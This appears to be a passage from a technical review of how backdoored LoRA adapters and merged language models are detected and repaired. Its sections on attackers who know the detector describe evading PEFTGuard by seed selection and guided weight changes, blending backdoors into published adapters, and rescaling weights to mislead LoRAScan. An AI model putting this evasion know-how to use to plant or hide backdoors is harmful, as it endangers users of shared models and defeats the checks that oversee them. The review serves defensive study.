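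Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets used to train their clean adapters, but for the poisoned ones they give only the trigger types and poisoning rates. Their detector may therefore have recognised the training data rather than the poisoning. The test results partly rule out the simplest case, in which all the poisoned adapters were trained on Alpaca, one of the datasets used for the clean ones. A detector that recognised only Alpaca would have flagged the 13 clean Alpaca adapters in the test set, but theirs flagged none. It could still have relied on the dataset if the poisoned adapters were trained on data that none of the clean adapters used. It could also have relied on a difference in training settings.

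The lack of variety in the backdoor's output is a more serious problem. In the experiments of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the poisoned adapters used for calibration and testing had the same two triggers and the same type of output, and differed only in their random seeds. In the poisoned Llama adapters, the strongest direction of one attention matrix pointed towards that output. Among the 20 words this direction favoured most, the highest-ranked form of "hack" had an average rank of 4.75 at a 5% poisoning rate, and no form of the word appeared in the clean adapters' top 20. The detector doesn't use these words, but it may respond to the pattern that learning this particular output leaves in the singular values. A clean adapter that learned a fixed phrase, such as a standard disclaimer, might show the same pattern.

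PADBench gives a rough way to check whether the output matters, because some of its backdoors produce an ordinary label and others produce text that the genuine task would never call for. These are the results for rank-256 LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B:

| Dataset | Backdoor output | PEFTGuard accuracy | Z-PEFT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 attacks) | Ordinary label | 98–100% | 92–100% |
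| Film reviews (4 attacks) | Ordinary label | 99–100% | 94–96% |
| Question answering | Insult | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction following (2 datasets) | Toxic text | 100% | 100% |

On these adapters, both detectors were perfect when the output was foreign to the task and slightly worse on average when it was an ordinary label. But on some other adapters with toxic outputs, Z-PEFT's accuracy was 90% at rank 2,048, and PEFTGuard's was 98% with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The differences in the table are small and the tasks differ, so these results only hint that unusual outputs make detection easier. Still, the high accuracy on ordinary labels shows that neither detector depends entirely on new words.

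PEFTGuard doesn't seem to depend on a reliable backdoor either. PADBench includes adapters trained with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The average attack success rate for these was only 11%, yet PEFTGuard identified every poisoned one. It must have been responding to traces of training on the poisoned data. Catching failed attacks may still be useful to a defender, but relying on these traces makes the detector's accuracy on PADBench weaker evidence that it can find backdoors made in other ways.

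A fairer test would include clean models trained on the trigger and on the backdoor's output, but without the hidden rule that connects them. The studies differ in how close they come:

| Study | Same task data in both groups | Output also in clean training data | Trigger also in clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Only for ordinary labels | Apparently not |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Not stated | Apparently not | Apparently not |
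| Lelle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bulut | Yes | Yes, in two control groups | Yes |

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, their method for finding triggers had often ranked the real trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control model. The method could therefore find a phrase the model had learned to recognize, but could not show that the phrase activated anything.

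Bulut's strictest control used exactly the same answers as the backdoored model, including the suspicious addresses, but changed the questions to ask for those addresses, so the model had no reason to learn a hidden rule. GPT-6 Astra flagged only 3 of 320 such models. This barely tested whether it could tell a rule from a word, because Bulut found that the suspicious word hardly ever appeared on these models' pages. The base model could already write such an address when asked, so the extra training had little to teach it. The test does show that the page rarely picks up words merely because they were in the training data.

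### Attention weights and feed-forward weights

PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use only attention weights, although experiments on where backdoors sit found their effects mainly in the feed-forward part. The near-perfect results are compatible with those experiments because the language-model adapters in PADBench modified only attention matrices, so their backdoors had to be there. When Sun and colleagues trained adapters that modified only the query, key or value matrices, PEFTGuard reached 100% accuracy on each kind.

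None of these three detectors has been tested on backdoored adapters that also modify feed-forward weights. Lelle's adapters modified both attention and feed-forward weights, and the average norm of the attention matrices had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.992 for the feed-forward matrices. With only four clean adapters, the size of that difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that attention weights still carry some evidence of a backdoor when training can also store it in feed-forward weights. The three detectors use only attention weights, so they would have no data to analyze from an adapter that modified only feed-forward weights.

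## How the detectors fare on new models, new attacks and evasive attackers

Most of the near-perfect scores come from test adapters made the same way as the detector's training adapters. Someone scanning real uploads would also encounter other base models, ranks and kinds of trigger, and some attackers would know how the detector works.

### A larger base model

Lelle repeated the prompt-injection experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with the same task, trigger, rank and training settings, this time with four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones. The best statistic on the 1.5B model had been the standard deviation of the normalised norms across an adapter's 196 matrices. On the 7B model, its AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.645, and none of the 19 statistics exceeded 0.70.

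| Spread of norms (first three rows in millionths) | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for clean adapters | 104.3 | 61.3 |
| Average rise with poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| AUC predicted from the gap | 0.998 | 0.57 |
| AUC observed | 1.000 | 0.645 |

The predictions assume bell curves of equal width. They differ slightly from the observed values, but samples this small easily explain that. The 1.5B experiment had 4 × 30 = 120 pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter. At an AUC of 0.998, only about 0.2 of those pairs would be in the wrong order on average, so a perfect result is unsurprising. In the 7B experiment, the predicted number of pairs in the right order was about 43 out of 76, and the actual number was 49. Each clean adapter belongs to 19 pairs, so a single unusual one could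 account for the difference. Even if poisoning had no effect, the AUC would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 around 0.5, so the result doesn't establish that the statistic is better than guessing on the 7B model.

The random seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. The statistic varied by at most 2.7 millionths among adapters with the same seed but different numbers of poisoned examples, and by up to 6.4 millionths among adapters with the same number of poisoned examples but different seeds. Lelle attributes the seed's effect to the starting values of the adapter's matrices, although the seed also set the order of the training data.

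Uneven use of the seeds may account for most of the small rise that remains. Nine of the 19 poisoned adapters used the seed that gave the highest values, compared with one of the four clean ones. Fifteen of the poisoned adapters were split evenly among three seeds, and their average was 61.4 millionths, almost the same as the clean average. The other four averaged 63.6 millionths. All four used the high-scoring seed and had at least 20 poisoned examples, so the experiment can't show whether the seed or the number of poisoned examples raised their values.

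On the 7B model, the average norm of the feed-forward matrices best separated poisoned adapters from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.697. With the threshold set at the highest value for any clean adapter, it caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would do at least that well about 11% of the time, and Lelle tried 19 statistics, so the best result could be due to chance.

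PEFTGuard was almost perfect on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, so a 7-billion-parameter model isn't too large for weight comparison. Its adapters modified only attention matrices and had different tasks from Lelle's, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But PEFTGuard uses the whole weight difference, while most of Lelle's statistics only summarise norms, which is probably why they failed.

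The statistic also may not have been detecting the backdoor itself on the small model. Lelle's single 1.5B adapter with five poisoned examples scored 110.1 millionths, well above the highest clean value of 105.2, even though its backdoor never worked. The adapters with 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors usually worked, averaged only 108.5. The statistic may be responding to contradictory training data, since a poisoned example is an injection labelled "benign" and the adapter may have to change more to fit it. If so, an adapter trained on an honest dataset with a few labelling mistakes could also be flagged.

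### Other base models and ranks

On Llama 3.2 1B, the spread of the norms was useless but their average separated all six adapters. The highest clean average was 179.1 millionths and the lowest poisoned one 181.0, a gap of 1.1%. Poisoning also changed different matrices on different base models:

| Change in average norm with poisoning | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | +0.4% to +1.4% | +0.7% to +1.5% | +0.7% to +1.6% |
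| Gate projection | +2.9% | +1.7% | +4.1% |
| Up projection | +2.6% | +3.6% | +2.8% |
| Down projection | +1.9% | +0.4% | −1.2% |

The gate, up and down projections are the three feed-forward matrices in each layer. In the 7B column, the three heavily poisoned adapters share one seed, while the clean adapters use four different seeds, so the seed may explain part of the difference. Even without that column, a rule that looked for growth in the down projection would work on the small Qwen model but get the direction of the change wrong on Llama.

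Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that the best statistic depended on the base model: the strongest direction's share of the total for Qwen2.5-3B, kurtosis for Llama-3.2-3B and entropy for Gemma-2-2B. Poisoned adapters can score higher than clean ones on one model and lower on another, so they measured each statistic's usefulness without assuming either in advance. They then described 2,104 adapters from all three base models by the same five statistics. Adapters for the same base model had an average cosine similarity of 0.32, compared with −0.15 for adapters from different ones. The base model evidently affected these statistics more than poisoning did, which supports their decision to fit a separate detector for each base model.

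PEFTGuard has a more basic problem, because it needs inputs of a fixed shape and matrix sizes vary between base models. Sun and colleagues mention that they shrank the inputs to a common size and still detected backdoors well, but they leave open whether such a classifier would work on a base model that wasn't in its training data.

Changes in rank are easier to deal with. Lelle's thresholds have to be reset for each rank, but the clean and poisoned adapters remained separate at ranks 8 and 32, with three of each at each rank. At rank 8, the clean values ran from 77.5 to 81.3 millionths and the poisoned ones from 82.9 to 85.5, even though the backdoors worked only about half the time. Part of the difference between ranks may be an artefact of how Lelle defines the norm, which uses BA alone and omits the constant α/r that scales the product when the adapter runs. Including the constant would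 roughly double the rank-8 values and halve the rank-32 ones, so the statistic would fall with rank instead of rising.

PEFTGuard needed little adjustment for different adapter ranks. Sun and colleagues trained it on rank-256 adapters and tested it on eight other ranks from 8 to 2,048. Accuracy was at least 96% and AUC at least 0.995 at every rank tested. A pattern learned from the full weight difference seems to transfer between ranks much better than a threshold on the size of that difference.

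### Kinds of trigger the detector has never seen

The four attacks on news classifiers in PADBench use different kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure, or a biblical writing style. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one kind at a time and tested it on all four. Everything else stayed the same, including the base model, the task and the topic label that the backdoor produced. The table gives accuracy, with the AUC in brackets:

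| Trained on | Tested on rare word | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on structure | Tested on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% (1.00) | 50% (0.67) | 50% (0.72) | 50% (0.66) |
| Fixed sentence | 54% (0.85) | 98% (1.00) | 54% (0.89) | 64% (0.97) |
| Structure | 57% (0.83) | 61% (0.85) | 99% (1.00) | 95% (0.99) |
| Style | 50% (0.80) | 50% (0.72) | 50% (0.85) | 100% (1.00) |

Accuracy was 50% in six of the twelve transfers, which a detector would get by giving every adapter the same label. The detector presumably labelled them all "clean", since the clean adapters were of the same kind as those in training. The backdoors also all produced the same output, so the detector must have learned something specific to the kind of trigger.

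In the six transfers with 50% accuracy, the AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.85, so the poisoned adapters still tended to score higher than the clean ones, but not high enough to cross the threshold. Moving the threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy. If the scores followed bell curves, an AUC of 0.85 would allow an accuracy of about 77%. Even then, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch only about one poisoned adapter in five, which is far too few for scanning a hub.

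When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on three kinds of trigger and tested it on the fourth, accuracy improved a great deal, to between 90% and 95% for each kind they left out. They also changed the method, using a form of training that pulls adapters with the same label together and pushes the others apart, and then averaging the weights of three classifiers. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the wider range of triggers. Accuracy on the familiar triggers fell to between 93% and 95% in three of the four combinations. If the error rate on unfamiliar triggers were the same for clean and poisoned adapters, PEFTGuard would wrongly flag 5,000 to 10,000 of every 100,000 clean adapters.

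A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on QLoRA (which stores the base model at low precision during training), LoRA+ (which trains the matrices A and B at different speeds) and DoRA. On AdaLoRA, however, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0.000.

An AUC of zero means that every poisoned adapter scored below every clean one, so reversing the scores would have separated them perfectly. Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank leads to a different backdoor pattern, but this doesn't explain why the order reversed completely. Since PEFTGuard works on AdaLoRA adapters when trained on them, a defender could read the adapter type from the configuration file and choose the classifier trained on that type, but would have to know that the wrong one fails.

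### Attackers who know the detector

If a detector's scores vary by chance, an attacker may be able to evade it without disguising the backdoor. Suppose poisoned adapters score three standard deviations higher on average than clean ones, and the detector's threshold gives a 1% false positive rate, so it catches 75% of poisoned adapters. An attacker could train ten adapters with different seeds, run the detector on each, and upload the one with the lowest score. The detector catches this attacker only if all ten scores exceed the threshold, which has a probability of 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, if the scores are independent. With a gap of five standard deviations, the probability would be about 96%, so a detector needs a much wider gap when attackers can choose which adapter to upload.

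The attacker can also adjust a finished adapter to get past the detector. Sun and colleagues tested this on film-review classifiers for Llama-2-7B. They assumed a strong attacker with a copy of PEFTGuard trained on the same data with the same settings, which is plausible because PADBench is public. The attacker either added random noise to the weights or used the copy to guide the changes. These are some of the results:

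| Change to the poisoned adapter | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Share that PEFTGuard passed as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Heavy random noise | 65% | 79% | 0% |
| Guided changes, crude method | 45% | 14% | 92% |
| Guided changes, finer method, mild | 97% | 98% | 16% |
| Guided changes, finer method, medium | 97% | 79% | 65% |
| Guided changes, finer method, strong | 97% | 46% | 100% |

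The strong version of the finer evasion method got every adapter past PEFTGuard and left clean accuracy at 97%. It weakened only the backdoor, a change users wouldn't notice. Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion significantly degrades both the adapter's ordinary performance and its backdoor. That is true of the crude method, which more or less destroys the adapter, but not of this one.

The damage to the backdoor is probably smaller than the average attack success rate of 46% suggests. The standard deviation was 48 percentage points, close to the 50 points expected if every backdoor either worked perfectly or not at all. So if the reported spread is across adapters, as it seems to be, nearly half the backdoors still worked almost perfectly and the rest failed. An attacker could test each adapter before uploading it and would need only about two attempts to get one that works.

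This is close to a worst case for the defender. An attacker whose copy of the detector was built from other adapters would probably do less well, so a hub could make evasion harder by keeping its training collection private. It could also add evasive adapters to the collection, although attackers could then adapt again. On the other hand, these attackers changed their adapters only after training. An attacker who trained an adapter to evade the detector might keep more of the backdoor.

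Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt to their detector. They suggest that an attacker who did could spread the malicious change more evenly over the matrices or over more directions. They expect this to weaken the backdoor, but they didn't test it and describe robustness to such attackers as an open problem.

### Altered adapters and merge ingredients

Chen and colleagues, who studied attackers that alter other people's published adapters, also tested PEFTGuard. They added backdoors to four public adapters: a safety judge, a chatbot, a tool for masking personal information and a medical question-answering model. With the main version of the attack, the backdoors worked on 67% to 82% of triggered inputs, and no adapter's score on its genuine task fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. PEFTGuard passed all the clean adapters and caught none of the altered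 ones.

Chen and colleagues explain this partly by the attack's blending of poisoned weights with clean ones, which they argue makes the backdoor hard to isolate. But they don't say which adapters they trained PEFTGuard on. In Sun and colleagues' own experiments, training on the wrong kind of trigger was enough to cut accuracy to 50%, the same score a detector would get by passing every adapter in a test set that is half clean and half poisoned. Chen and colleagues used both fixed sentences and topics as triggers, on adapters for four different tasks, so a poor match between training and test data seems at least as likely an explanation as a stealthy attack.

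Running the same classifier on crudely poisoned adapters for the same tasks would help tell these explanations apart. If it caught those and missed the altered ones, the blending would explain the misses. Chen and colleagues mention a detection rate of 0% "across all evaluated attacks". If this includes the cruder attacks they used for comparison, the classifier was unsuited to these adapters. They give no AUC for PEFTGuard, so it isn't clear whether a different threshold would have helped.

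LLMScan, a detector that runs the model and examines its internal computations, was tested on different attacks. It caught 72% and 89% of the altered adapters with a sentence trigger, but only 22% and 25% of those with a topic trigger. In all four cases, its AUC was lower for the blended attack than for adapters trained from scratch on heavily poisoned data. For the safety judge, for example, it was 0.75 compared with 0.89. Blending therefore seems to make backdoors harder to detect, at least for this detector.

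The backdoors fired on 7% to 35% of inputs that lacked the full trigger, including deliberate near misses such as a different politician in place of the intended one. Ordinary users would presumably set them off less often, but a careful tester might notice.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether malicious merge ingredients could be identified by the direction of their task vectors. For each task vector in a merge, they averaged its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from all the others. In one example, the malicious ingredient, which was meant to make merged models answer harmful requests without a trigger, had an average distance of 0.9634, while the benign ones ranged from 0.9625 to 0.9798. They report that malicious ingredients fell within the benign range in every setting. They also measured how well the malicious and benign vectors formed separate clusters. The score was 0.0215 on a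 scale from −1 to 1, where values near 0 mean that the groups overlap.

This comparison could hardly have detected even a very large malicious component, because the vectors were already almost at right angles. A distance of 0.9634 means a cosine of 0.0366. If a clean vector with that cosine gained a malicious part half its length, at right angles to it and to all the other vectors, the cosine would fall to 0.0366/√1.25, or 0.0327. The distance would rise by about 0.004, less than a quarter of the width of the benign range.

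Zhang and colleagues blame the variety among task vectors, which a better baseline would reduce. The malicious model was an instruction-following model, so a defender could compare it with others of that kind instead of with models for maths or medicine. Fine-tunes for the same task can be much more alike, as Pawlak and colleagues' image models were.

### Better baselines

A defender could try to avoid many of these failures by comparing each file with clean ones that match its base model, rank, adapter type and task as closely as possible. The defender could also train clean adapters with many seeds and judge several statistics together. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

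Matching the base model seems essential, since the best statistic and the direction in which it changes can both depend on the base model. Matching the rank is necessary for thresholds on norms but apparently not for PEFTGuard. Matching the task may also be unnecessary with enough statistics, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues pooled clean adapters from eight datasets and still separated all the clean and poisoned test adapters. This is weak evidence, though, because their poisoned adapters may have had different training data from the clean ones.

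Lelle proposes comparing a suspect adapter with the average of several clean adapters that have different seeds. For a single statistic, this can't improve the AUC, because subtracting the same average from every score leaves their order unchanged. More seeds would make the threshold more reliable, but the suspect's own seed would still add noise to its score. Lelle argues that more clean adapters would not make detection work on the 7B model, which is correct for a detector that uses one statistic and one threshold.

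Additional adapters are much more useful to a defender who combines statistics, because some of the noise may cancel. Suppose the seed moves the norms of the attention and feed-forward matrices up or down together, with a standard deviation of 2. Each norm also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and poisoning raises only the feed-forward norm, by 1. The feed-forward norm alone detects poisoning with an AUC of 0.64. Subtracting the attention norm from it removes the shared noise and raises the AUC to 0.95.

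Lelle tested a similar combination, the ratio of attention norms to feed-forward norms. Its AUC was 0.992 on the 1.5B model but only 0.526 on the 7B model, so this ratio didn't cancel the noise. A better combination of the 196 norms may exist, but four clean adapters are far too few to find it. Lelle leaves joint statistics to future work.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues provide the best support for combining statistics. They matched the base model, rank and layer, and got better results with all twenty numbers than with single statistics on average. But their calibration and test adapters shared the same triggers, so they didn't test the detector on an unfamiliar kind of attack.

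That knowledge makes detection much easier. Suppose a detector uses twenty independent statistics with normally distributed scores, and a backdoor shifts them by three standard deviations in some combined direction. A detector designed to test for that direction catches 75% of such backdoors at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector trained only on clean adapters has no information about the direction, but it can measure how far a suspect lies from the clean average in all directions at once. Ordinary variation in the other nineteen directions then obscures the shift, so this detector catches only about 16% at the same false positive rate. For a shift of five standard deviations, the figures are 99.6% and about 72%. Detection can therefore work without examples of the attack, but it needs a considerably stronger signal.

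Training PEFTGuard on several kinds of trigger is a compromise between these two cases. The results on triggers left out of training suggest that different backdoors share some features, at least when the task and output stay the same. A harder test would leave out a kind of trigger, a kind of output and a task together, and give the attacker access to the detector.

Matched baselines are also more practical for a model hub than for a user checking one download. PEFTGuard can work with as few as 100 training adapters, and many adapters take little compute to train, so a hub could build baselines for popular base models and common tasks. Training 100 clean adapters for every combination of ten base models, ten tasks and four ranks would take 40,000 runs, plus more for poisoned adapters. A user with one suspicious adapter has less reason to train a baseline, because even one clean adapter for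 the same task requires suitable data, and the user could then use that clean adapter instead.

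## What running or repairing a suspect model adds

Besides comparing weights, a user with one suspicious adapter can run it on chosen inputs or block requests that affect it strangely. They can also try to weaken any backdoor without first deciding whether there is one.

### Testing with probe phrases

Lelle also built a behavioural detector for the prompt-injection classifiers. It puts a probe phrase in front of each of the 60 test injections, records the share that the adapter labels as benign, and repeats this for every phrase on a list. Two statistics summarise the results:

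mean = average share over all phrases

gap = highest share for any phrase − mean

A backdoor that responds to only one phrase mainly raises the gap, while one that responds to many related phrases also raises the mean. For an adapter with 15 poisoned examples, 28% of injections got through with the most effective phrase, and the mean was 7%. With 25 poisoned examples, the figures were 100% and 30%. For a clean adapter, they were 2% and almost zero.

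The list had 21 phrases: the exact trigger, five other citations of internet standards, and 15 phrases of other kinds, such as rare words and claims of authority. Lelle tested shorter versions of the list on the 1.5B Qwen model, with 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones:

| Probe phrases | AUC of gap | AUC of mean | Poisoned adapters caught, threshold at highest clean value |
|---|---|---|---|
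| All 21 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 with either statistic |
| 20, without the exact trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 with either statistic |
| 15, without any internet standard | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 with the gap, 26 with the mean |

The detector didn't need the exact trigger if its list contained a similar phrase, because these backdoors also responded to other internet standards. Without a similar phrase, it missed only adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were still unreliable. The weight statistic had flagged the adapter with five poisoned examples, but the detector passed it. That backdoor never worked, so testing behaviour was more useful here than the weight statistic.

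The 2.5-percentage-point threshold for the gap carried over to other base models much better than the weight thresholds did. It flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on Qwen 7B and all three on Llama 1B, and passed the one clean adapter tested on each. This makes sense because the share of mislabelled injections means the same thing on every base model and should be close to zero for any good classifier.

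But two clean adapters are too few to estimate the false positive rate reliably, and the threshold is very low. Each injection counts for 1.7 points, so two mistakes on one phrase can be enough to flag an adapter. In a later experiment with 45 phrases, a clean adapter for the 1.5B model had a gap of 3.1 points, which the original threshold would have wrongly flagged. A longer list makes a high score on one phrase more likely by chance. Raising the threshold to 10 points would have avoided this false alarm and still caught all nine poisoned adapters on the other base models, but only about 80% of those on the 1.5B model.

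The later experiment used the trigger that imitates an administrator's authorisation. Three poisoned adapters let through 67% to 90% of injections when the trigger was present. With every related phrase removed from the list, their gaps were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, while the clean adapter's was 2.9, so the gap did not distinguish poisoned adapters from the clean one. The mean worked a little better. It was 0.4% for the clean adapter and 1.4%, 0.8% and 1.9% for the poisoned ones, and the original threshold of 0.8% flagged two of the three but missed the one with the strongest backdoor.

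A defender could search for trigger phrases automatically instead of guessing them. Lelle tried this on three clean and three poisoned adapters, starting from 64 random phrases and improving them one token at a time. The search separated the two groups perfectly, but with only six adapters, that could be luck. Lelle calls this an easy test with fully effective backdoors, but adapters with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success of only 31%, so the result may be more encouraging than Lelle suggests.

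All these tests require the defender to know what a wrong answer looks like. A classifier with two labels can give only one wrong answer for an injection. A chat model could recommend a brand, insult someone or insert a web address, and a defender who didn't know which of these to count would need a broader measure of change.

### Looking for the attacker's output or its internal effects

Target inversion searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to write a fixed phrase after a trigger may be unusually likely to finish that phrase when given its opening words, even without the trigger. The detector BAIT uses this approach to reconstruct candidate phrases from the model's output probabilities and scores them. When Zhang and colleagues ran BAIT against RogueMerge, the planted web address scored 0.38, far below BAIT's threshold of 0.85. Target inversion also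 suits only backdoors with a fixed output. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests has no single phrase to reconstruct.

LLMScan instead examines the model's internal computations. On the published adapters that Chen and colleagues altered, its F1 score was 0.81 and 0.89 for the two with sentence triggers, but only 0.53 and 0.58 for the two with topic triggers. Even these low scores overstate how well it detected poisoned adapters. It caught only 22% and 25% of those with topic triggers, so its F1 score for catching them can't exceed 0.36 and 0.41, even with no false alarms. The reported scores may be averages that also give credit for recognising clean adapters. LLMScan did poorly on topic triggers because it missed most of the poisoned adapters. Chen and colleagues blame low precision, meaning too many false alarms, but it flagged only 4% and 1% of the clean adapters in these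 two cases.

Topic triggers are harder to find partly because they add nothing odd to the text. ONION, a filter that looks for words that make a text less fluent, caught 3% to 5% of inputs with sentence triggers and none with topic triggers. A backdoor tied to a fixed sentence can depend on a few particular tokens, but a topic can come up in countless wordings, so a backdoor tied to a topic probably has to use the same internal features that a clean model uses to represent it.

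But the tasks also differed. The sentence triggers were in the safety judge and the tool for masking personal information, while the topic triggers were in the chatbot and the medical model. Open-ended answers may be harder for LLMScan to analyse whatever the trigger. The poisoning method doesn't explain the difference, because adapters trained directly on heavily poisoned data showed the same pattern. LLMScan's AUC on those was 0.89 and 0.95 for the sentence triggers and 0.72 and 0.67 for the topic triggers.

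### Blocking triggered requests

A user who can't tell whether an adapter has a backdoor can still try to stop triggers from reaching it. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, a defence developed partly at Michigan Technological University, watch the adapter's A matrices, which compress the model's internal state at each token into a few numbers. They found that a trigger tends to produce a large spike at a few tokens. For each prompt and each adapted matrix, LoRAScan computes

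spike score = M × log(1 + M/m)

where M is the largest activation at any token and m is the average over all tokens. With an average of 1, a peak of 2 gives a score of 2.2 and a peak of 4 gives 6.4, so the score rises faster than the peak.

Before deployment, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose spike scores vary least. It then checks each incoming prompt against the normal range for those matrices and rejects the prompt if their average score is too high. Monitoring the selected matrices caught 98.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 81% for monitoring all adapted matrices and 55% for monitoring a random 5%.

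These figures come from 75 backdoored adapters for five chat models. LoRAScan also let through 96.6% of clean prompts, took about 12 seconds to set up for each adapter, and added 30 milliseconds per prompt. BEAT, which did well on merged models, was much less reliable on these adapters, catching between 3% and 94% of triggered harmful requests depending on the base model.

LoRAScan's false positive rate is 3.4%, but its threshold would reject only about 0.1% of ordinary prompts if their scores followed a bell curve. One likely reason for the gap is that LoRAScan uses the same 40 prompts to select the steadiest matrices and to measure how much they vary, which makes them look steadier than they are. Specialised requests might cause more false alarms, since the 40 prompts are general instructions. The tests didn't cover adapters for specialised tasks such as maths or medicine.

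Obidov and Guo didn't test attackers who know about the defence, although they mention that an attacker could train an adapter to produce smaller spikes. The way LoRAScan selects matrices may be an easier target. A publisher can scale A up and B down by the same factor without changing the adapter's behaviour, but this also scales the variation in that matrix's spike scores and so affects which matrices LoRAScan monitors. Ranking matrices by their variation relative to their average score would fix this, because the factor would cancel out.

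Each prompt that a filter like this rejects is a possible trigger, so a defender could add phrases from that prompt to a list of probes and check whether they change the adapter's behaviour. The filter doesn't show whether an adapter is safe before anyone uses it.

### Weakening the backdoor in the weights

Repair can also go ahead without a verdict, provided that it does little harm to clean adapters. The PEFTGuard team tried three repairs on a film-review classifier whose backdoor always worked:

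| Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Further training on clean examples | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0% | 64.6% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |

Fine-mixing combines the suspect weights with the base model's weights and then trains the result on clean data. For an adapter, mixing in the base weights shrinks or removes part of the weight difference, much as merging dilutes each model's changes, and the clean training restores the genuine task. The attack success rate without an attack was 4.6%, so fine-mixing left little of the backdoor. The 0% attack success rate for DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that never gave the attacker's label would also score 0%, with an accuracy of about 50% on a balanced two-label task.

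Training on clean examples alone has given very different results in different studies:

| Setting | Attack success before | After clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review classifier | 100% | 10% |
| 75 chat-model adapters (Obidov and Guo) | 97% | 9% |
| Maths adapters for Llama-3-8B (Huo and colleagues) | 77% | 78% |
| RogueMerge ingredient, tested after merging (Zhang and colleagues) | 99% | 98% |

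The amount of clean training and how firmly the attacker planted the backdoor may explain much of this. Clean training also had a serious side effect on Llama-3, which lost much of its ability to refuse harmful requests. The average for the 75 adapters doesn't show this. The share of harmful requests that Llama-3 answered fell from 86% to 52% with the trigger but rose from 3% to 52% without it, so the trigger no longer made a difference. The other repairs that Obidov and Guo tested, including pruning weights and storing them at lower precision, left average attack success at 91%.

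For merges, the simplest repair is norm clipping, which shortens any task vector that is longer than a chosen limit. Zhang and colleagues describe its cost as prohibitive. They measure usefulness by dividing the merged model's score on each task by the base model's and averaging the ratios, so 100 means no improvement over the base:

| Merge | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| With the RogueMerge ingredient, no clipping | 99.3% | 132 |
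| Limit of 1.5 | 80% | 130 |
| Limit of 1.0 | 40.5% | 123 |
| Limit of 0.5 | 0% | 112 |
| All ingredients clean, no clipping | 0% | 123 |

A clipping limit of 1.0 lowers the malicious merge's score by nine points to 123, the same as an honest merge, but the backdoor still works 40.5% of the time. The unclipped malicious merge scores higher partly because the attacker trained the ingredient to be useful after merging. Removing the backdoor completely loses 11 of the 23 points that an honest merge gains over the base. That is a considerable loss, but it might be acceptable where a backdoor would be dangerous. These figures don't include the effect of clipping an entirely clean merge, which also matters because a user doesn't know in advance whether an ingredient is malicious.

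Zhang and colleagues also tried distillation, training the malicious ingredient to imitate a smaller, trusted model before the merge. This reduced attack success to 60% and left usefulness at 130. Clipping at 1.5 gave the same usefulness but left attack success at 80%. The stricter limits removed more of the backdoor but reduced usefulness more.

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* describes a more selective method, which learns two masks that mark entries of the task vectors to reset to their base values. One mask targets entries that several tasks share, where the ingredients tend to interfere with each other. The other targets entries especially sensitive to small artificial changes in the input images, which stand in for the unknown trigger. The method adjusts the masks in turn, with the aim of keeping the merged model accurate on both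 ordinary and altered images. It needs unlabelled images from every task, but no information about the trigger.

In tests on image classifiers, this lowered attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about one point. That reduction is small, given that the best existing merging method left attack success above 70% on the affected tasks when two of the six models being merged had backdoors. Resetting entries to their base values also can't remove weaknesses in the base model itself, and some triggers that survive merging exploit those weaknesses.

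### Steering the model back towards refusal

LoRA-Patch, the defence from Huo and colleagues, is for backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests. It leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal state as it runs:

1. Run the trusted base model and the suspect model on sets of harmful and harmless prompts. In each layer, subtract the average internal state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result is the model's refusal direction, which influences whether it refuses.
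2. Scale the base model's refusal direction to length 1 and call it b. Take the part of the suspect's direction at right angles to b, scale it to length 1 as well, and call it o.
3. In each of the last eight layers, add 1.1b + 0.6o to the model's internal state on every input.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because the patch always pushes the model towards refusal. Huo and colleagues tested it on adapters trained for school maths, with 5% of the data poisoned and five kinds of backdoor. These are the averages:

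| Base model | Attack success, before → after | Maths accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% → 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% → 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% |
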